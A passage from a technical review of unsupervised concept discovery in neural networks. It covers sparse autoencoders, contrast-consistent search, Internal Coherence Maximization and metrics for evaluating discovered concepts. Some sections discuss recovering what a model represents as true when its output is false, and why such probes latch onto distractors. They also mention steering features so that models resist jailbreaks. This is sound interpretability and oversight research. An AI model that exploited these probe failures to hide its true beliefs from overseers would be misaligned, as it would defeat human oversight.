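where O stands for what the sensors record. The reasoning is that sensors change together in characteristic ways during a step, whatever the objects look like.

The actual training loss is different. The system hides one or more sensors and reconstructs all of them from Z and any that are still visible. Good reconstruction lowers the second entropy in the formula but does not guarantee high mutual information. If Z recorded everything, reconstruction would be perfect, but both entropies, and therefore their difference, would be 0. Hiding all three sensors, which is one of the seven options, does push Z towards recording everything.

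*HiMaCon* also estimates the conditional mutual information after training. For the two cameras, the estimate was 3.80, compared with 2.01 for a version that always hid all the sensors. Each estimate is calculated by adding and subtracting four neural estimates, so it could be too high or too low. Mutual information is the paper's stated aim, but the training loss only approximates it.

A second loss trains Z to help predict what the sensors will record at the end of the current step. The system finds the steps by cutting the recording wherever Z has changed by more than a threshold, and it varies the threshold to get longer or shorter steps.

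The concepts helped robots that learned by imitation. On 90 simulated tasks, adding prediction of Z to training raised the success rate of one control method from 46.6% to 74.8% and of another from 75.1% to 89.6%. With the best rival source of concepts, the rates were 73.4% and 87.7%. For a real robot putting cups into containers, the success rate with new arrangements rose from 53.3% to 73.3%.

### Formulas without names

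Learning a vocabulary saves the work of labelling every concept, and it can turn up properties that nobody had thought to label, such as the calibration patches. Except in S²COPE, however, the resulting concepts have no names. When De Santis and colleagues trained their model to separate even from odd digits, its ten concepts turned out to correspond to the ten digits, although the labels gave only the parity. A rule based on them might be

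Even ↔ c₂ ∨ c₃ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₇ ∨ c₁₀

which means nothing to a reader until someone looks at the images behind each concept and writes "Zero" or "Four" in its place. The numbering is arbitrary and can change with each run. Some concepts are also hard to name or unreliable. On CIFAR100, one of them grouped objects with white backgrounds, and a photograph of a turtle switched on a concept that mostly stood for trucks.

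Even if the concepts have names, the on-off variables may not be enough to write a formula for the class. LCBM calculates its weights from the embeddings, so it can assign two images with the same concepts switched on to different classes, which would make a truth table contradictory. BotCL avoids this problem if its scores are close to 0 or 1, because the class depends only on the scores.

None of these papers trains a rule network on the concepts it discovers. With only the ten digit concepts as inputs, nothing would lead such a network to single out parity.

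## Finding concepts in language models by sparsity and by logical consistency

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents a token by a long list of numbers called activations. The activations hold a lot of information about the text, but each number usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers cannot identify concepts by looking at one number at a time. Sparse autoencoders express the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. Another approach searches for a particular concept, such as truth, using the logical relations that its values should satisfy. Neither method needs labels for training, but people still have to interpret what it finds.

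### Sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation list x into a list z of feature values, which is usually longer than x but consists mostly of zeros. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. One common loss is

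L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, applied here to the feature values instead of the weights. Suppose x is a single feature's direction, with length 1, and λ is 0.2. If the feature is off, the loss is 1. If it has value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest at z = 0.9, where it equals 0.19. The penalty therefore also makes the values of features that are present slightly too small. The TopK version has no penalty and sets all but the K largest feature values to zero.

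Good reconstruction requires z to carry information about x, but this loss differs from mutual information in two ways. Squared error, unlike mutual information, depends on the distances between activations. The loss also does not favor features that are on for half of all tokens. Switching a rare feature on that often would worsen both terms, because it would add the feature's direction to activations that do not contain it. Rare concepts can therefore have their own features, but each lowers the average loss only a little, so a small autoencoder will leave many of them out.

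Sparsity also has a trivial solution, in which an autoencoder with one feature for every training example could reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single active feature. *Interpretability as Compression* describes this preference for extremely wide and sparse autoencoders and proposes measuring the length of the whole description instead. A wider autoencoder needs more bits to identify each active feature, for example 17 bits when there are 131,072 features.

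In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to assigning each token's activation to a single vector, as in clustering. Their method chooses the vector from a learned list and uses it to help reconstruct the activations of a later layer. To test it, they removed the chosen vector's direction from the representation of a sentence and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. Across twelve combinations of model and data set, their method caused the largest drop in five, plain clustering in three and sparse autoencoders in two.

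### Different seeds, different features

If a sparse autoencoder found the concepts that a model uses, training it again should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Because the features come in no particular order, they paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

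By this measure the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features, and autoencoders with 131,000 features for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features still made sense. For example, one seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other seed responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

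The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with more features. It was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders had found overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

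Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later studied how much the unstable features matter. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and of the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but they were not pure noise. In an artificial model with known features, several runs found the same low-dimensional space, such as a plane, but described it by different directions. Locatello and colleagues' example of size and brightness has the same ambiguity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features.

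Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines families of related concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

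An autoencoder can describe such a loop compactly, with a few features that are active for every day and whose values give the position. It can also divide the loop into stretches, with separate features for each. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two, with many overlapping features that are each only partly selective. They call this dilution. Dilution is another possible explanation for unstable features, because there are many equally good ways to divide a loop. It also means that someone inspecting one feature at a time may never notice the loop. To find features that together represent a structure like this, the researchers fitted a model of which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other.

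*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most optimistic account. They assume that representations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that, under suitable conditions, autoencoders of increasing size recover more and more of these, starting with the most common. A small autoencoder's features should then reappear in larger ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

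These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, only 2% of those in the largest autoencoder, so most of its features could still depend on the seed. The common concepts seem fairly reproducible, and the doubt is mainly about the many rare ones.

### Controlling false discoveries

With tens of thousands of features, some will match any given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, dealt with this by a statistical method called knockoffs. He took the 512 most active features from an autoencoder for a small language model and recorded their values on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. For each feature he generated an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the labels. A classifier then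 received all 1,024 inputs, and each feature's score was

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of clear losers gives an estimate of how many of the clear winners are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158, which implies that at most 11 features scored below their copies by that margin or more. If the copies are valid, the expected share of false discoveries among the 129 is at most 10%. But Enkhbayar generated the copies as if feature values followed a normal distribution, and a sparse autoencoder's values don't, because they are often exactly zero.

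He also concludes that the remaining 75% of the features are noise or spurious. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A feature about grammar or geography can be genuine without helping to predict whether a review is positive. The test also needs labels, so it can show which features are useful for a known task but cannot validate a whole set of unlabelled features.

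### Known and unknown concepts

Two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders in 2025 disappointed many researchers. As Peng, Movva and colleagues recount, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activations, even with few or noisy labels. On the benchmark AxBench, which tested 500 concepts, simple methods were better than sparse autoencoders both at detecting a concept and at steering a model to write about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

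The detection result is not surprising, because processing the activations cannot add information about basketball, and imperfect reconstruction suggests that some is lost. The features could still have made the information easier to use, but they did not in these tests.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these tasks all begin with a concept already chosen. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, for example which properties of a headline make people click on it. A prompt or a labelled classifier would need a list of candidates to answer that question, and an autoencoder supplies one. For news headlines, the features included protest, economic inequality and "how to" questions. This distinction fits the published results well, but the features are still unstable, so a second run might produce a partly different list.

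The negative result on steering is not final either, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can beat the simple baselines. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and found only a weak association between how interpretable the features were and how well they worked for steering.

### Choosing words by mutual information

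Sparse features have no names, so researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* that this method favours repeated phrases over topics. A text has one overall topic but a new linguistic pattern at almost every word, so patterns dominate these passages even when the feature also encodes the topic.

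Wu and colleagues' method looks for the small set of words V′ that has the most mutual information with C, the knowledge that a feature encodes. It chooses the words from a fixed vocabulary in which each word appears only once, however common it is. The entropy of C is the same for every set of words, so the method only has to minimise the conditional entropy H(C|V′), as in InfoGAN. Here, mutual information only helps to describe the features and does not influence which ones exist. Wu and colleagues report that their word sets are more varied and describe topics better than those of earlier methods. They also used the word sets to choose which features to adjust so that a model would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

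### Concepts as sets of examples

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect sparse features to logic in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as the set of examples to which it applies, and identify each feature with the set of examples that activate it, much like the support of a rule. A group of features represents the examples that activate all of them, which is a logical "and".

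Imagine an autoencoder for digits in which feature 1 is active for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and feature 2 for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their combination selects 0, 2 and 4. Two operations connect examples and features. For a set of examples A, f(A) is the set of features that are active on every example in A. For a set of features M, g(M) is the set of examples that activate every feature in M. The two fit together as follows:

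A ⊆ g(M) if and only if M ⊆ f(A)

Both sides mean that every example in A activates every feature in M. If we start from the digit 2 alone, f gives both features, and g then gives 0, 2 and 4. No combination of these two features can single out the 2, because 0 and 4 also activate both.

A set of examples and a set of features form a "formal concept" if each determines the other through f and g. The two features above give four such pairs: all ten digits with no features, the even digits with feature 1, the digits up to 4 with feature 2, and {0, 2, 4} with both. These pairs form a lattice when ordered by inclusion of their example sets. The order corresponds to "if … then". If a third feature were active only for 0, 4 and 8, all its examples would also be examples of feature 1, which gives the rule "if feature 3 then feature 1", just as "if Nine then Odd" holds because every nine is odd.

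These formulas are less expressive than those of a rule network because combinations of active features can express "and" but not "or" or "not". Zhang, Lin and colleagues also prove a geometric limit for autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so any combination that includes two points also includes every point on the line between them. A combination can therefore select a cluster inside a ring, but not the ring without the cluster. Even when a combination is possible in principle, training may not find it. The lattice also describes features from only one training run, so both the features and the rules could change with another seed.

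### Contrast-consistent search

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, which people must then search for interesting ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) look for a single concept, whether a statement is true, and use logic to define the training signal. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through a frozen language model and records the activations at the end of each.

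The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. A probe, which is one weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each question is the sum of two terms:

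consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Since exactly one of the two statements is true, the probabilities should add up to 1 and the smaller should be 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The consistency and confidence terms each have a trivial solution on their own, as fairness and firmness do. Burns and colleagues do not compare their loss with mutual information, but their confidence term plays the same role as firmness, and their consistency term plays part of the role of fairness. A probe with a loss of 0 labels exactly one statement in each pair "true", and therefore half of all statements, so the mutual information between statements and labels is 1 bit. A probe can also reach 1 bit without a loss of 0, for example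 by labeling both answers to one question "true" and both answers to another "false".

Consistency applies to one pair at a time, so small batches do not bias it, unlike fairness, which applies to a whole data set. Consistency also places no condition on how many questions have the answer "yes", but subtracting the averages does. The subtraction makes the probe's average total before the sigmoid the same for the "Yes" statements as for the "No" statements, so the probe cannot confidently answer "yes" to every question.

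The loss does not determine which of the two groups is the true one, because a solution with zero loss still has zero loss after "true" and "false" are swapped. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better accuracy. Across five language models and ten data sets with equal numbers of each answer, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. In another test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that the method can recover what a model represents as true even when the model's output is false.

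### Why logical consistency does not pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, in any pattern, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0, and one of them is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. A probe that answers "yes" whenever the question contains an even number of letters therefore has zero loss. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and all of them give zero loss.

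They also proved a version for imperfect probes. If the loss is slightly corrected to treat "true" and "false" symmetrically, reversing both of a probe's probabilities for any set of questions changes its answers but not its loss. As with the 126 equal splits of the digits, something other than the objective must determine which probe is chosen, and Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the one by Locatello and colleagues. The theorems show only that such probes exist. A weighted sum of activations cannot express every pattern, so in practice the result depends on which properties stand out most in the activations.

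The researchers tested this with distractors. In the first experiment, the task was to say whether a film review was positive, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two methods without any consistency condition, k-means and the direction of greatest variation between the paired activations, also learned the distractor.

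In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt didn't include her opinion on the example and only showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers for texts about companies and gave the right answers for other texts. The other methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

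Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with better consistency conditions. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. They concede that their probes may detect something simpler than Alice's opinion, such as whether the word "positive" appears twice. One attempted remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups the activations and then subtracts the averages within each group to remove a conspicuous distractor along with the last word.

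### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a condition on how the answers to different questions fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. It rates a labelled data set D by

U(D) = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

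The sum measures mutual predictability. P is the probability that the language model assigns to label y_i given the other examples and their labels. P is high when all the labels follow one idea that the model can infer from examples, such as "this solution is correct". The contradictions are simple ones, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, or labeling response A better than B and also B better than A.

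Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the method builds up the set step by step:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two examples involved and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
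5. Lower the temperature T a little and return to step 2.

With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only 2% after a thousand steps. The method can therefore correct early mistakes, and it still worked moderately well when all eight initial labels were wrong.

Mutual predictability resembles the negative conditional entropy of each label given the others. ICM has no term that rewards the entropy of the labels themselves, and giving every example the same label makes each label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues rely on the logical consistency condition to prevent this. It works for comparisons between two responses, because "A is better" and "B is better" cannot both be true. Without the condition, the search almost always ended with identical labels. The condition is weaker for single answers, since labeling every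 answer false creates no contradiction, but the search still rarely gave them all the same label.

The next step was to train language models on the labels. All figures are accuracies in per cent. The supervised column shows results for models trained on correct labels, except in the third task, where the labels came from crowdworkers.

| Task | ICM | Supervised | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
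| Is a solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 75.1 |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

The blog posts tested a skill that models have and people mostly lack, since human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

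The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this rule, and accuracy was no better than chance. People therefore still have to describe the task and check that the model interprets the description as they intended.

### What does the work, and when it fails

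*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* offers a theoretical explanation. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. In a code based on the model's probabilities, less probable sets have longer descriptions, so maximising coherence means choosing the set with the shortest description. A set with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, for example. Preferring short descriptions is sensible when labels are scarce, but the sun poems show that the set with the shortest description need not be the intended one.

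Other follow-ups suggest that ICM's search may be more elaborate than necessary. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compared it with simpler methods. One of these, bootstrapping, repeatedly asks the model to label the data, showing it its own earlier answers as examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. In an edit to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the blog post that introduced ICM, the writer says that such experiments left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". In the comments on the same post, a researcher reports that CCS does about as well as a version of ICM that trains a probe, so part of the gap in the table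 may come from training a whole model instead of a probe.

Language models' ability to represent other people's opinions misled CCS, but it can also be useful. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label examples as a particular group of people would, then used those examples to steer a model towards that group's values. The prompt specifies whose point of view to take, so the method does not need to find the truth.

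Canavan and colleagues point out that in most earlier data sets, no property is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They removed these advantages one at a time and compared CCS, bootstrapping and other methods, including probes trained with labels on an easier task.

Most methods sorted political statements by leaning rather than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to randomly chosen solutions of maths problems also made the methods less accurate. To test unbalanced data, the researchers used sequences of computer commands of which 99% or all were safe, as might happen in a search for rare malicious code. To test questions without a definite answer, they mixed maths problems with statements of political values, for which a good method should give an uncertain answer. No method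 did reliably well on any of these tests. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised probes, in case at least one had found the right concept, and adding labels from the easier task to rule out wrong concepts. Both approaches helped in some cases but did not solve the problem.

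## How discovered concepts are tested and named

When people have labelled the concepts, researchers can check a concept classifier by comparing its scores with the labels. A concept learned without labels has no set of correct answers to check against. It is an unnamed, numbered unit, say c₇, and another training run may produce it as c₂ or not at all. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, though a bad concept can score well on any of them. They compare the units with labels kept out of training, measure how much information the units carry, change a unit's value to see what happens to the output, or ask people what a unit's images have in common.

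### Matching concepts to held-back labels

The first step is to decide which unit to compare with which label. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) pairs them one-to-one, as clustering studies do with groups and classes, using the correlation between each learned concept and each labelled one. To test the layer that predicts the class, it then uses the pairing to put the true concept labels in the order of that layer's inputs, feeds them in and measures the accuracy of the predictions. A model with good concepts can still fail this test if it has learned the wrong rules for combining them. If there are more units than labels, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) pairs them greedily, matching the unit and label that fit best, setting both aside, and repeating this until every label has a unit.

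A looser method, best-match scoring, compares each learned concept with the label it fits best, so several concepts may match the same label. This inflates the scores of models with many concepts. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and the held-back labels are Even and Low (0 to 4). Model A has two concepts. One is active for exactly the even digits, and the other is active for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives it an F1 score of 0.8 for Low. Model B has ten concepts, each active for exactly the even digits. All ten get a perfect F1 score of 1 for Even, although the model has no separate concept for Low.

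| | Average F1, best match for each concept | Average F1, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Best-match scoring gives model B a perfect score even though it has learned nothing about Low. One-to-one matching has to pair Low with one of the copies of Even, and that pair scores 0.6 because three of the five even digits are low.

One-to-one matching doesn't fully remove the advantage of having many concepts. A random group of five digits has an F1 score of at least 0.8 for Low in 26 of 252 cases, or about 10%. Among twenty random groups, the chance that at least one reaches that score is 89%, and the matching leaves out the others. A comparison is therefore fair only if the models have similar numbers of concepts, or if a control shows how well random groups would do.

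De Santis and colleagues gave their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) and its rivals as many concepts as there were labels. They call their measure a best-match score in one place, but report matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Even or odd | Sum of digits | CIFAR100 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
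| ProtoPNet | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| LF-CBM | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

LCBM's concepts were the closest to the labels on four data sets and tied with LF-CBM's on skin lesions, although LF-CBM used a vision-language model that had prior information about which concepts to look for. But a score of 0.55 on birds means that a typical concept agrees only loosely with the attribute it stands for.

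F1 requires each concept to be on or off. For concepts that are lists of numbers, or embeddings, *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced the concept alignment score. It groups the examples by their embeddings for one concept and calculates how much the groups reveal about the concept's label:

homogeneity = 1 − H(label | group) / H(label)

The score averages homogeneity over all concepts and over different numbers of groups. The scale is strict. If there are two equal groups of images, with wheels in 80% of one and 20% of the other, homogeneity is only 0.28. With many groups, the measure becomes too lenient. If every example is its own group, homogeneity is 1 for any embedding, and grouping examples into random pairs already gives about 0.5 for a label that applies to half of them.

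LCBM scored between 0.63 and 0.86, while no other model exceeded 0.27. Several others scored 0.01 to 0.05, which would be impossible if the average included very small groups, so De Santis and colleagues must have used far fewer groups. LCBM may have scored higher because it grouped birds by species. Where attribute labels are the same for a whole species, grouping them this way gives a perfect alignment score for every attribute. In *Concept Embedding Models*, the embeddings for "has white wings" formed small clusters of birds of the same kind.

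In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for finer concepts inside labelled ones. They trained a concept embedding model on coarse labels such as "contains vegetables", then applied sparse autoencoders to the embeddings to find parts of that concept, such as "contains onions". To check the results, they used a concept bank, a list of finer labels they had left out of training. They assigned each label in the bank to the discovered concept with the highest ROC-AUC, if that was above 0.7. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random example with the label scores higher on the discovered concept than a random example without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

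On five data sets, the average ROC-AUC of the matched concepts was between 0.85 and 0.93. This average excludes discovered concepts that matched nothing in the bank, so it doesn't show how many discoveries were meaningful. Hill and colleagues also dropped the unmatched concepts from the final model. Their control, a network of the same design without labels for the finer concepts, is more informative. It scored between 0.73 and 0.88 after the same kind of matching, so the discovered labels added between 0.04 and 0.15.

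ROC-AUC can also be high when a unit is a poor detector of a rare concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show onions, and a unit is on for 70% of these and for 20% of the others. Its ROC-AUC is 0.75, which passes the cut-off. But the unit is on for 2,050 images, of which only 70 show onions, so its F1 score is 0.07.

All of these scores measure agreement with whatever labels were available. Xiang and colleagues' "orange circular marker" concept exposed a real fault in a skin lesion classifier, but it would have matched nothing in a list of medical terms.

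### Information and completeness

Information measures don't require concept labels. An information plane is a graph that tracks the mutual information between the concepts C and the input X, and between C and the class Y, during training. De Santis and colleagues found that most of the older models lost information about the image as they gained information about the class, while in LCBM both quantities rose throughout training. They interpret this as a sign of richer concepts. That is plausible, but a model that copied the whole image into its embeddings would also have high mutual information between C and X.

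In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues count some of this extra information as a fault, which they call leakage. Leakage occurs when a learned concept carries more information about the class, or about other concepts, than its true label does. Suppose concepts A and B are independent, each is present in half of all images, and the class is 1 if at least one of them is present. The true value of A gives 0.31 bits about the class. A network can put more information about the class into its score for A by setting the score to 0.1 when both concepts are absent, 0.4 when only B is present and 0.9 when A is present. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is always right about A, but the unrounded score also determines the class, so it carries all 0.81 bits. In a similar experiment, Parisini and colleagues found that in a model with weak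 concept supervision, the score for one concept strongly predicted both the other concept and the class.

In one medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model's score for tumour grade may also encode information about the spread, which a doctor reading the score cannot see. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that embeddings may make models less interpretable, because richer representations tend to leak more of this kind of information.

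*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), however, argues that if the available concepts do not fully determine the class, it is unclear under which definition of interpretability leakage makes a model worse. It also argues that even a partial explanation is useful, since experts also explain their decisions partially. This is a fair defence of models whose explanations are openly presented as incomplete. It is less convincing when a user sees only which concepts are on, while the class also depends on hidden details in the embeddings, as in LCBM. Without true labels, nobody can calculate how much of a discovered concept's information is leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it.

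The mutual information gap measures whether each known factor has a unit of its own. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) defines it as

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z₁; v_k) − I(z₂; v_k)] / H(v_k)

where v_k is one of K known factors, and z₁ and z₂ are the units with the most and second most information about it. Units with continuous values need some approximation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for example, sorted the values of 10,000 examples into 20 bins.

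Suppose the factors are Striped and Red, which are independent and each true of half the images. If one unit copies Striped and another copies Red, the gap is 1 for each factor. If a third unit also copies Striped, the gap for Striped falls to 0 and the average gap falls to 0.5. The subtraction also lowers the score when two units each mix both factors, as with size and brightness in Locatello and colleagues' proof.

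But a single unit with four values, one for each combination of Striped and Red, also has a gap of 1, because it has 1 bit about each factor and no other unit has any. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, explain that the gap tests whether each factor is confined to one unit, not whether each unit stands for one factor. Of the five measures they examined, it was the only one that reliably tested what it was designed to test. However, a person who wants to name the units needs each unit to stand for one factor. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that strong regularisation gathered all the factors in one unit and made the gap large, so its experiments excluded such cases.

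Completeness concerns whether the concepts are sufficient for the model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, rebuild a network's activations from the concept scores alone, let the rest of the network make its prediction, and calculate

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

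If guessing is 10% accurate, the network 90% and the concepts 70%, the completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. Completeness is a score for the whole set of concepts, and removing one concept can change it abruptly. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of ten independent concepts is present. Nine of them predict it no better than guessing, so their completeness is 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

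In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues connected completeness to reconstruction. Their "model completeness error" is the smallest average error that any function of the concepts could make in reproducing the network's outputs. They proved that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the average distance between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the resulting change in the network's output, and L limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a difference. Concepts that reconstruct the activations well are therefore guaranteed to be nearly complete, whichever method found them. In tests on an image classifier with five discovery methods, the fidelity error was a tenth to a quarter of its upper bound, so the bound is quite loose. Training new functions to predict the outputs from the concepts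 reduced the error by at most about 9%.

Mutual information and completeness don't measure whether a person could understand the concepts. Four on-off concepts have 16 combinations, enough to give each of the ten digits a different one. Even if the combinations are assigned at random, the four concepts determine the digit, carry all 3.32 bits of information about it and are complete for any question about digits. But each concept is then on for an arbitrary set of digits. Both measures depend on the concepts in combination, while people read them one at a time. Kůr and colleagues say that meaning must be evaluated separately. Yeh and colleagues write that if a complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

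### Switching concepts off

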